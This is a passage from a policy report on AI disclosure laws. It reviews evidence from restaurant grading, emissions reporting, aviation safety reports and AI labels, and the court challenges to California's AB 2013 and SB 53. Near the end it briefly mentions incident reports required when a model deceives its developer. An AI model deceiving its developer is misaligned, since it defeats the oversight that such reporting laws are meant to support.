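A law that doesn't separate its purposes also lets companies choose among excuses. The company in the invented case could cite the danger when the writers asked about their messages, the writers' privacy when researchers asked to see the data, and trade secrets when journalists asked about the contract. Each excuse has some merit, so a regulator would find it hard to say the company had broken the law.

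Legislators can prevent much of this by stating which purpose takes priority for each piece of information. For example, they could let a company withhold details that would help an attacker until a fix is in place, but still require it to tell people that it has their messages. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, have no fix. For those, the law could require someone outside the company to review the secrecy every year.

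## What evidence shows about whether disclosure works

Researchers can test whether disclosure leads to better choices, fewer accidents or better-informed people. AI disclosure laws are too new to have produced much evidence, so most of the evidence comes from older disclosure rules for restaurants, factories, airlines and software.

### When disclosure should change behaviour

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil describe successful disclosure as a cycle:

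1. People get the information while making a decision they would have to make anyway, in a form they can use.
2. Some of them decide differently.
3. The disclosing organisation notices, or expects it.
4. The organisation improves what it does, because that is easier or more profitable than hiding the problem.

A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window is a good example of disclosure that can change behavior. Diners see it while deciding whether to go in, and an owner who loses customers over a C has a reason to clean the kitchen. The full inspection report on file at the health department contains more information but probably won't affect what diners or owners do.

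Where information appears can matter even when its content stays the same. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 percent at low-scoring restaurants, relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants with an alert also became less likely to receive a second one, so disclosure seems to have changed the restaurants' behavior as well as their customers'.

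### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and by January 1998 the county was issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its inspection score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A brought in 5 percent more than those with a B.

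Better scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20 percent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that supporters cited the hospital finding in most of the debates it identified.

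Ho and colleagues were planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much for them to detect even a 20 percent effect. They went back to Los Angeles with hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where Jin and Leslie had used five years, and added decades of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the grade cards arrived. Its main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell just as far:

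| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy at the time, they found the same apparent effect of grading. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared after they corrected the statistical model.

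In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, though it remains pronounced against the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, perhaps because restaurant chains raised standards everywhere at once. But a spillover does not readily explain why illness fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles, or why the decline began before the cards were introduced, whereas the contaminated eggs explain both.

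This doesn't show that grading fails, because Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in an earlier working paper that improved methods can't reliably detect even substantial effects when a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They also did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. Diners probably did respond to the cards, but without the hospital data it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. This uncertainty also matters for the theory of disclosure, because Fung, Graham and Weil had treated Los Angeles as a model of how disclosure should work.

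### Emissions reporting

Stronger evidence comes from rules that make companies report their greenhouse gas emissions without requiring any cuts. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let part of a California climate-reporting law stand and credited studies showing emissions reductions of about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Three studies have results that match those figures, and all three compare the change in emissions at sites or companies covered by a reporting rule with the change elsewhere over the same period.

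Two of the three studies concern an American emissions disclosure programme that began in 2010 and covers most facilities emitting more than 25,000 tons a year. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) compared covered and exempt power plants in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Tomar (2023) compared American industrial facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing since 2004, in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*. In the third study, *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) examined a 2013 rule that required listed companies incorporated in the UK to disclose their total emissions in their annual reports.

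| Study | Covered group | Compared with | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants above the threshold (16,075 yearly observations in all, 2004–2018) | Exempt US power plants | 7 percent, per unit of electricity |
| Tomar | US industrial facilities, in a programme covering over 6,200 | Canadian facilities | 7.9 percent |
| Downar and colleagues | Listed British companies, 2009–2018 | Listed companies elsewhere in Europe | About 8 percent |

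The studies agree despite making very different comparisons, which is impressive, but the power-plant result has a serious problem. Companies that owned both kinds of plant reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report and let them rise by 25 to 56 percent at the exempt ones. Suppose a company's covered plant emits 75,000 tons a year and its exempt plant emits 15,000. If the first cuts its emissions by 7 percent and the second raises them by 35 percent, each changes by 5,250 tons and the total stays the same. In the later journal version of the study, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction no longer holds for the firm as a whole. The 7 percent may itself be too high, because it comes from a comparison with exempt plants, some of which were getting dirtier.

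This objection applies less to the other two studies. Tomar found no sign that facilities had cut production or moved it abroad, and the facilities seem to have invested more. Downar and colleagues counted each company's sites across Europe, though they couldn't rule out a shift to sites outside it. The size of the British effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a 16 percent reduction from the same rule. Their data came from companies' voluntary reports and private estimates, whereas Downar and colleagues used figures that outside verifiers had checked for Europe's carbon market. Downar and colleagues' lower estimate is therefore probably more reliable.

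Tomar found no strong evidence that investors, customers or the general public pressured facilities to cut emissions. Instead, managers seem to have used the disclosures to compare their facilities with others. Facilities that emitted more than similar ones later made larger cuts, but only when Tomar measured the gap with data their managers could have seen at the time. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, so fear of future rules may have given managers a reason to act on the comparison. However, Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests pressure from shareholders.

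Publication itself seems to have mattered. American facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency didn't publish the figures until January 2012. Tomar found no significant reduction while only the agency could see them. This result is weaker than the main one because it relies on estimates of what facilities emitted before they had to measure their emissions. In Britain, however, emissions fell even though each site's figures were already public and the new rule mostly just gave readers the totals.

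### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

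The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and passes on warnings. The regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, except for accidents and crimes. The system has since received more than two million reports.

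The effect of confidential reporting on aviation accidents is much harder to establish. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines were also adopting ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and new training for crews. There was no similar group of airlines without confidential reporting for comparison. The number of reports doesn't help either, since a rise could mean that flying had become more dangerous or that people had become more willing to report problems.

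Fatal crashes are also too rare for their number to show whether reporting works. Suppose a country expects eight in a decade and reporting prevents a quarter of them. The expected number falls to six, but even if reporting did nothing, there would be six or fewer nearly a third of the time. The problem is worse with AI catastrophes, since everyone hopes there will be none, with or without reports. Nobody will be able to show statistically that SB 53 prevented one. Evidence for the safety justification will have to come from earlier steps, such as how many reports reached someone who could fix the problem and how often that person fixed it.

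Aviation shows that these steps can work and that people report more readily to a body that won't punish them. California's law gives developers that report incidents no comparable protection.

### Notices, confessions and labels

Hardly anyone reads notices. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and almost nobody objected to a clause in the terms of service that gave the company their first-born child.

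Disclosure can also leave people worse off when they read it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they did not disclose this incentive and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, so they earned less than they would have without the disclosure. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. If the bank's chat assistant Emma told applicants that the bank profits most from its longest loans, they would also find it hard to know how much of the advice to ignore.

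Experiments have found that labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, even when people believe the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Some participants read that an AI had written their message, others read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

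Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments in which a warning didn't remove a deepfake's influence, even though a fake recording is false evidence and not just an argument. Participants watched someone appear to confess to wrongdoing, and many who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person.

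People react strongly when someone admits to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted professors, analysts, designers and others less when they disclosed AI use than when they said nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use, but someone deciding whether to disclose must also consider the chance of not being caught. If a designer would lose 20 clients by admitting AI use and 30 by being exposed, she will lose fewer on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Voluntary labels will therefore come mostly from unusually honest people, who will lose business to those who stay silent. This is a decent argument for a legal duty to disclose, as long as somebody enforces it.

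### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these are normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that compulsory disclosure is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies convey it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well.
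2. Each of these tasks is difficult, and failure at any one of them is enough to defeat the purpose.
3. Unfamiliar, complex decisions need more explanation than people will read, and simplifying it leaves out what they need.
4. Each new disclosure competes for attention with all the others.
5. So disclosure will usually fail, and better drafting won't rescue it.

Lawmakers rarely notice how disclosures add up because they consider them one at a time. A notice that takes two minutes to read seems harmless, but someone who received 15 a day would need half an hour to read them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that many people don't want to study the decisions that disclosures are meant to inform and would rather have advice from someone they trust. Meanwhile, disclosure lets legislators look active and lets companies answer complaints by pointing to the form the customer signed.

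Restaurant grades once seemed an exception to disclosure's poor record. As Ho and colleagues recount, Ben-Shahar and Schneider called the grades an "emblem of simplification" but later doubted the "sensational" drop in illness, and the reanalysis has since supported their doubts. Ho and colleagues also cite research on other well-known schemes, which found that nursing home report cards had a "minimal" effect on patients' choices and that heart surgery report cards reduced social welfare because hospitals became choosier about which patients they treated.

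The argument is strongest against notices that leave ordinary people to make difficult choices alone. It is much weaker against emissions reporting, where the readers who mattered seem to have been plant managers and perhaps shareholders, who already understood the subject and had reasons to care. The public did not need to read the reports. A carbon tax might have cut emissions by more than 8 percent. The American programme began as preparation for policies of that kind, but Congress never passed them.

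### What this means for AI disclosures

AI disclosures meet Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions to different degrees.

| | Does it enter a decision people already make? | Does the discloser have reason to improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sometimes, when a large customer chooses a supplier | Yes, if rivals or officials can compare it; otherwise it can promise less |
| Training-data summary | Sometimes, if it covers what a buyer needs | Weak, because detail invites lawsuits |
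| AI label | Yes, whenever someone looks at the content | Weak, because honesty costs trust |

Safety frameworks have the right sort of reader in rival developers, who, like plant managers, know the subject and worry about future laws. But the facilities in Tomar's study could compare tons of carbon dioxide, often for individual boilers and furnaces, while safety frameworks are mostly prose, so a company can't easily tell whether it is more careful than a competitor. Frameworks would be more likely to improve practice if they included a few comparable figures, such as how many days outside evaluators had with a model before its release.

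Power companies let emissions rise at the exempt plants, and AI developers could respond to SB 53 in a similar way. The law's public reports cover only released models, so a developer that wants to avoid publicity could keep its riskiest uses in-house. Evaluations of the law should therefore cover the whole company, including its unreleased models.

Developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but Tomar's result gives some reason to doubt that a confidential report changes a company's behaviour by itself. Confidential warnings about specific hazards can still work when the recipient acts on them, for example by patching a pump, whereas emissions reports seem to have worked by showing companies how they compared with each other. A confidential summary would neither lead to action nor give companies that comparison if the agency receiving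 it lacked both the staff to question it and the power to order a change.

The British experience is fairly encouraging for training data. If collecting scattered figures in one place was enough to reduce emissions, a public body that gathered every developer's summary into a single searchable table might achieve more than adding another item to the disclosure form. But putting vague entries in a table would not make them more precise. Downar and colleagues point out that emissions are unusual among social and environmental topics because companies can measure them physically and outsiders can verify them. California's data summaries have no comparable measure, and the European ones have only a few, such as the share of content from the largest websites.

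Labels meet the first condition better than anything else on the list, since the viewer sees the label and the content together. Their weakness is that "AI-generated" doesn't mean a message is false, whereas a restaurant's C grade does mean its kitchen is dirtier than most. People who ignore the label when judging a policy argument may even be reasoning well. The deepfake experiments are more troubling, because there the label did bear on whether the evidence was real.

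### When a disclosure changes nothing

A safety or welfare justification for disclosure fails if neither readers nor disclosers act differently as a result, because only the burden of disclosing remains. Evidence that readers found the information interesting or approved of receiving it would not change this.

An ethical justification can hold despite this evidence. If every applicant learns that Emma is a machine and carries on as before, the bank has still stopped deceiving its customers. The fall in trust that Schilke and Reimann measured harms the person who discloses, and it may be a reason to expect evasion, but it doesn't show that clients had no claim to the truth. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht mention an experiment in which different styles of explanation did not affect how fair people thought a decision was. That result matters much more to an agency that wants people to accept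 its decisions than to an applicant who wants to know why it turned her down.

Evidence can still count against a disclosure rule based on ethical duty, but only if it concerns what people know. The labels in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did not improve public welfare, at least by the measures used, but they did well by the ethical standard because nearly everyone who was told that an AI had written the message believed it. A licence agreement that only one shopper in a thousand opens fails by both standards, because the other 999 learn nothing from it.

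A right to ask for an explanation is different, because low use may be harmless. Most people never ask a credit agency how it scored them, and many presumably don't care. The right still protects the few who do, as long as the others know they could ask. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's result is harder to accept for someone who defends disclosure on ethical grounds. If disclosing a conflict of interest leads advisers to give worse advice, the customer ends up with less money even though the disclosure is honest. An adviser who owes her fair treatment may then have to give up the commission as well as disclose it.

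## How the stated reason affects survival in US courts

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it too. When California requires a developer to publish a summary of its training data, it decides part of what the developer says, which lawyers call compelled speech. The developer can ask a court to block the requirement even if the summary would be accurate.

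US courts review some types of compelled speech more strictly than others, because treating them all with the same suspicion would mean striking down requirements for ingredient lists and company accounts. They also compare what the state wants to achieve with what it makes companies say. A legislature's reason for requiring disclosure can therefore decide whether the law survives, although the kind of information it requires often matters more.

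### Three tests for compelled speech

A court usually begins by asking whether the speech is commercial. An advertisement is the clearest case, because it proposes a sale. The court normally applies strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, if the speech isn't commercial. For commercial speech, it asks whether the required statement is factual and uncontroversial, what interest the state is pursuing, and how closely the law fits that interest. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests and how well laws hold up under each.

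| Test | Applies to | What the state needs | How often laws survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | Rarely |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Sometimes |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden | Usually |

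*Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a ban on an electric utility's advertising. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to make him disclose those costs. The disclosure was accurate, prevented a misunderstanding and placed almost no burden on him.

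Judges disagree about whether the *Zauderer* test covers disclosure laws that don't correct misleading advertising, as most don't. Courts have applied it to cigarette and sugar warnings and to country-of-origin labels on meat. Some judges would confine it to disclosures that prevent deception, but that is still a minority view. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the question in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings. If the minority view prevailed, the reason for a law would determine which test courts applied. They could still apply the easiest test to a rule that makes a chatbot identify itself, because it prevents a deception, but they would apply a harder one to a rule requiring a training-data summary meant to help buyers compare products.

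Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres give certain information about their services, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges didn't think the warning forced shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts have since struck down warnings that two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, may cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

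### When a required report becomes an opinion

In three cases, the Ninth Circuit has separated ordinary business reports from more suspect kinds of compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they moderated posts in categories the state had chosen. The judges suggested that California could make companies publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. But the law also made them address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as racism and misinformation, so the court applied strict scrutiny.

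*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, concerned a law that made online businesses write reports on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because businesses had to "opine on" whether content might harm children. The companies would have given these reports only to the attorney general, in confidence, so a state can't count on avoiding the First Amendment by keeping a report private.

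The third case went better for the state. *Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report to the state about their prices. The usual definition of commercial speech fits these reports badly because, as the court put it, companies write them "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation". It reasoned that a court can still treat a report as commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, quotes this reasoning in its brief supporting California in the xAI case.

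### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013, the training-data law, took effect. It made three claims: that the law compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment, that it took xAI's trade secrets without compensation, and that it was too vague to follow. In its request for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement against xAI while the case continued, the company said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sue and posted their summaries.

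xAI wanted strict scrutiny, so it argued that the law was really about politics. A legislative analysis had included a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and xAI said California was trying to influence its models' answers by targeting the data behind them. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument. The complaint had come from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and nothing in the law asks developers about bias. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces, Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. His example was someone who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, so that she can judge whether the model is reliable enough for her purposes. The clinic choosing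 between two medical chatbots would have the same question.

On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused the injunction. He applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He said, though, that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a description of training data. He also thought the law was probably clear enough. "High-level summary" might be unclear alone, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used "dataset", another term said to be unclear, throughout its own complaint.

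California's victory was narrow. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but it needed to show that it was likely to succeed to get an injunction. More evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use in important decisions, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He also warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest. California would have to show that it wanted more than "transparency for its own sake".

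That warning concerns the weakest point of the public-welfare justification. Shen and colleagues found that the first summaries were so general that they would hardly change anyone's behaviour. A developer that posts a vague summary and faces no penalty creates evidence that the law doesn't directly advance the state's interest. If California demands more detail, the summaries become more useful to buyers, but developers have a better argument that the law makes them reveal their secrets. The wording that helped AB 2013 pass the legislature may therefore make it harder to defend in court.

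Both sides made the state's purpose a central issue on appeal. xAI argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted before Bernal, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the law served "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the state also argued, more specifically, that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where their biases or limitations might come from. Comparing products is a safe reason for the law, but finding biases is riskier because it gives some support to xAI's claim that the law is about politics.

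Outside groups offered the Ninth Circuit better reasons than curiosity. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels that could help, for example, parents choosing a chatbot for a child and companies that might become liable for a product they buy. Its brief cites the experiment on AI lemons and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test whenever a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. The institute wants people to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Courts may accept the interest in informing consumers more readily than the interest in informing citizens, because commercial speech is speech to customers.

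The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question is hard to answer if the state relies on public welfare, which could justify disclosing almost anything. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does, but developers must still post their summaries.

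The appeal could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling would undermine existing and future transparency laws. A ruling that *Zauderer* covers only deception would remove the easiest defence for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and for New York's RAISE Act. But the judges could decide narrowly, for example by finding that Bernal was right to wait for more evidence.

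### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), that property can include trade secrets, which are secret information that is valuable to a company because competitors don't have it. Hattingh (2026) explains the two forms of xAI's claim in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*.

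The more ambitious claim is that AB 2013 takes the secrets outright, as if the state had built a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no one who has won a trade secret case on this theory. xAI would have to show that the summary itself reveals a secret, not just clues to one. A developer can say that it filters its data without describing the filter.

The other claim is that the law damages xAI's property so badly that it amounts to a taking. Courts decide such claims by weighing three things:

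- How much economic damage the law does to the company.
- What kind of action the government took, including its public purpose.
- Whether the company could reasonably have expected, when it invested, that the information would stay secret.

The reason for disclosure matters to the second of these. Hattingh argues that the public might need training-data information to see where a model's knowledge is out of date. Researchers could also use it to assess whether someone has planted harmful material in the data, and buyers could learn whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it. Hattingh concedes that the public need is less obvious than with food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator alone might meet some of that need.

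xAI says disclosure would damage it economically because even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, such as an archive no rival had thought to buy, but much less plausible for a statement that a model was trained on public websites. Bernal accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found the claim unlikely to succeed because xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading", a phrase quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A company making this claim has to identify a secret precisely enough for a judge to assess it, preferably in a sealed filing.

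xAI's best point may be about timing. AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, so a company can't avoid the duty for those systems by staying out of the Californian market. Hattingh replies that a company entering a new industry with few rules couldn't reasonably assume that none would come, especially in a state that already requires disclosure of the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. Hattingh also warns that the longer companies invest under a promise of secrecy, the stronger such claims become. This favours passing disclosure laws early, even before legislators know exactly which details will matter.

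Hattingh considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act safer from takings claims because they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and because they exempt trade secrets. A company that can withhold its trade secrets has little to sue over, but readers of its disclosures have to trust its account of what is secret.

### Emissions, suppliers and forecasts: Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

Nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate-reporting laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would make companies with more than $500 million report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB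 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that roughly 1,971 companies would have to report under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261.

A divided panel of three judges reached different results for different parts of the laws:

| What companies must report | Kind of speech | Test | Result at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably constitutional |
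| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Their financial risks from climate change | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

The first kind of report survived because it states facts about a company's own activities that investors can use. According to WilmerHale, the majority compared emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may mean lower returns. No company had to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. The judges also accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting reduces emissions. They upheld the reporting duties without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

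California gave three reasons for requiring the emissions reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges accepted two of them, informing investors and reducing emissions. They rejected the third, preventing misleading speech, because the state hadn't presented enough evidence that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

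A company that buys parts from 500 suppliers doesn't know how much carbon dioxide each one emits. It would have to ask them all or use industry averages, and the judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify requiring reports on third parties' emissions. The state could instead encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. California also had no relevant evidence that third-party reporting reduces emissions. The judges thought the link between those emissions and an investor's decision was too weak to treat the reports as commercial speech.

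SB 261 failed for a different reason. To describe its climate risks, a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and distinguished them from records of past emissions, which a company can measure and others can check.

The ruling doesn't make every compelled prediction unconstitutional. American securities rules already require listed companies to describe the main risks to their business, and ordinary financial accounts include estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills. The panel objected to a combination of prediction, value judgment and political controversy, within a framework the state had prescribed. Its ruling decides only what California may enforce while the lawsuit continues, and further appeals are likely.

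The surviving part of SB 253 could still fall. The panel asked the lower court to decide whether the duty to report third-party emissions is severable, meaning the rest of the law can stand without it. If it isn't, California will probably lose the reports on companies' own emissions too.

### Applying the line to AI disclosures

The Ninth Circuit hasn't yet said how this reasoning applies to AI laws, so most of the following comparison is inference.

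| AI disclosure | Closest earlier case | Most exposed point | Likely prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | A company's own emissions | Whether the summary helps anyone decide | Fairly good |
| Published safety framework | Existing moderation policies, in *X Corp.* | Whether the state dictates which views it must contain | Uncertain, better if it describes existing practice |
| Public assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports, or the child-safety reports in *NetChoice* | Prediction on a disputed subject | Weakest |
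| Confidential incident report | Drug-price reports, in *Stolfi* | Whether a report no customer sees is commercial | Good |

Sokhansanj and Arnold think a training-data law is easier to defend when it requires facts, such as the sources of the data, than when it requires judgments about possible bias. Most of AB 2013's topics are factual. Whether a dataset includes copyrighted material can be a legal question about works the developer didn't create, but the developer of a large model can usually answer "yes" without examining each work.

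A safety framework falls in between. The judges in *X Corp.* were willing to let a state require companies to publish their existing policies, and a business customer might consult a framework before signing a contract. But SB 53 also dictates which topics a framework covers. A developer that thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated could argue that California is making it discuss its products on the state's terms. The state could reply that SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and describe its own methods. This freedom makes the frameworks less effective at preventing disaster, but it probably makes the requirement easier to defend in court.

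The catastrophic-risk summaries look most like what the court has blocked. A developer that writes "we judge the risk of a serious cyberattack to be low" is predicting how strangers will use its model and how well other people's defences will hold, and experts disagree about both. Unlike a company reporting under SB 261, the developer is discussing its own product and may have run hundreds of tests on it. A buyer might also care more about a dangerous flaw in a chatbot than an investor cares about a supplier's emissions. But the state lost in *NetChoice*, which also concerned companies' assessments of their own products.

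If a court applied strict scrutiny to those summaries, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but California would still have to show that requiring public forecasts was narrowly tailored to that interest. A company could point to alternatives such as confidential reports, state testing or direct safety rules. It could also ask for evidence that publishing forecasts prevents catastrophes, which nobody is likely to have because catastrophes are too rare. A court may therefore strike down a duty to publish forecasts despite its compelling safety aim, yet uphold a duty to publish facts that has the modest aim of helping a clinic choose a chatbot.

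Part of the risk summary could survive if legislators asked for the facts behind the forecast. Suppose a developer gave a model 40 hacking tasks and it completed 12. That result is a fact about the company's own product that an outsider with access could check, while the statement that the risk is low is a judgment. Requiring the test result and leaving the judgment voluntary would be safer in court. But the result alone can mislead readers who don't know how hard the tasks were, and a past test may be a poor guide to what the next model will do. The safety justification also relies on early warning, which usually involves prediction.

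Incident reports avoid most of this difficulty because they describe events that have already happened, and SB 53 requires little more than the basic facts. The exception is a report that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the developer must give an opinion about the risk as well as describe what happened. Since the reports go only to officials, California can more easily argue that the law is narrowly tailored. But reports that no customer will read are harder to classify as commercial speech, so the state might have to defend the requirement under strict scrutiny. It would still have a good chance of winning, because an agency can't respond to an accident it doesn't know about.

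### Where an ethical duty fits

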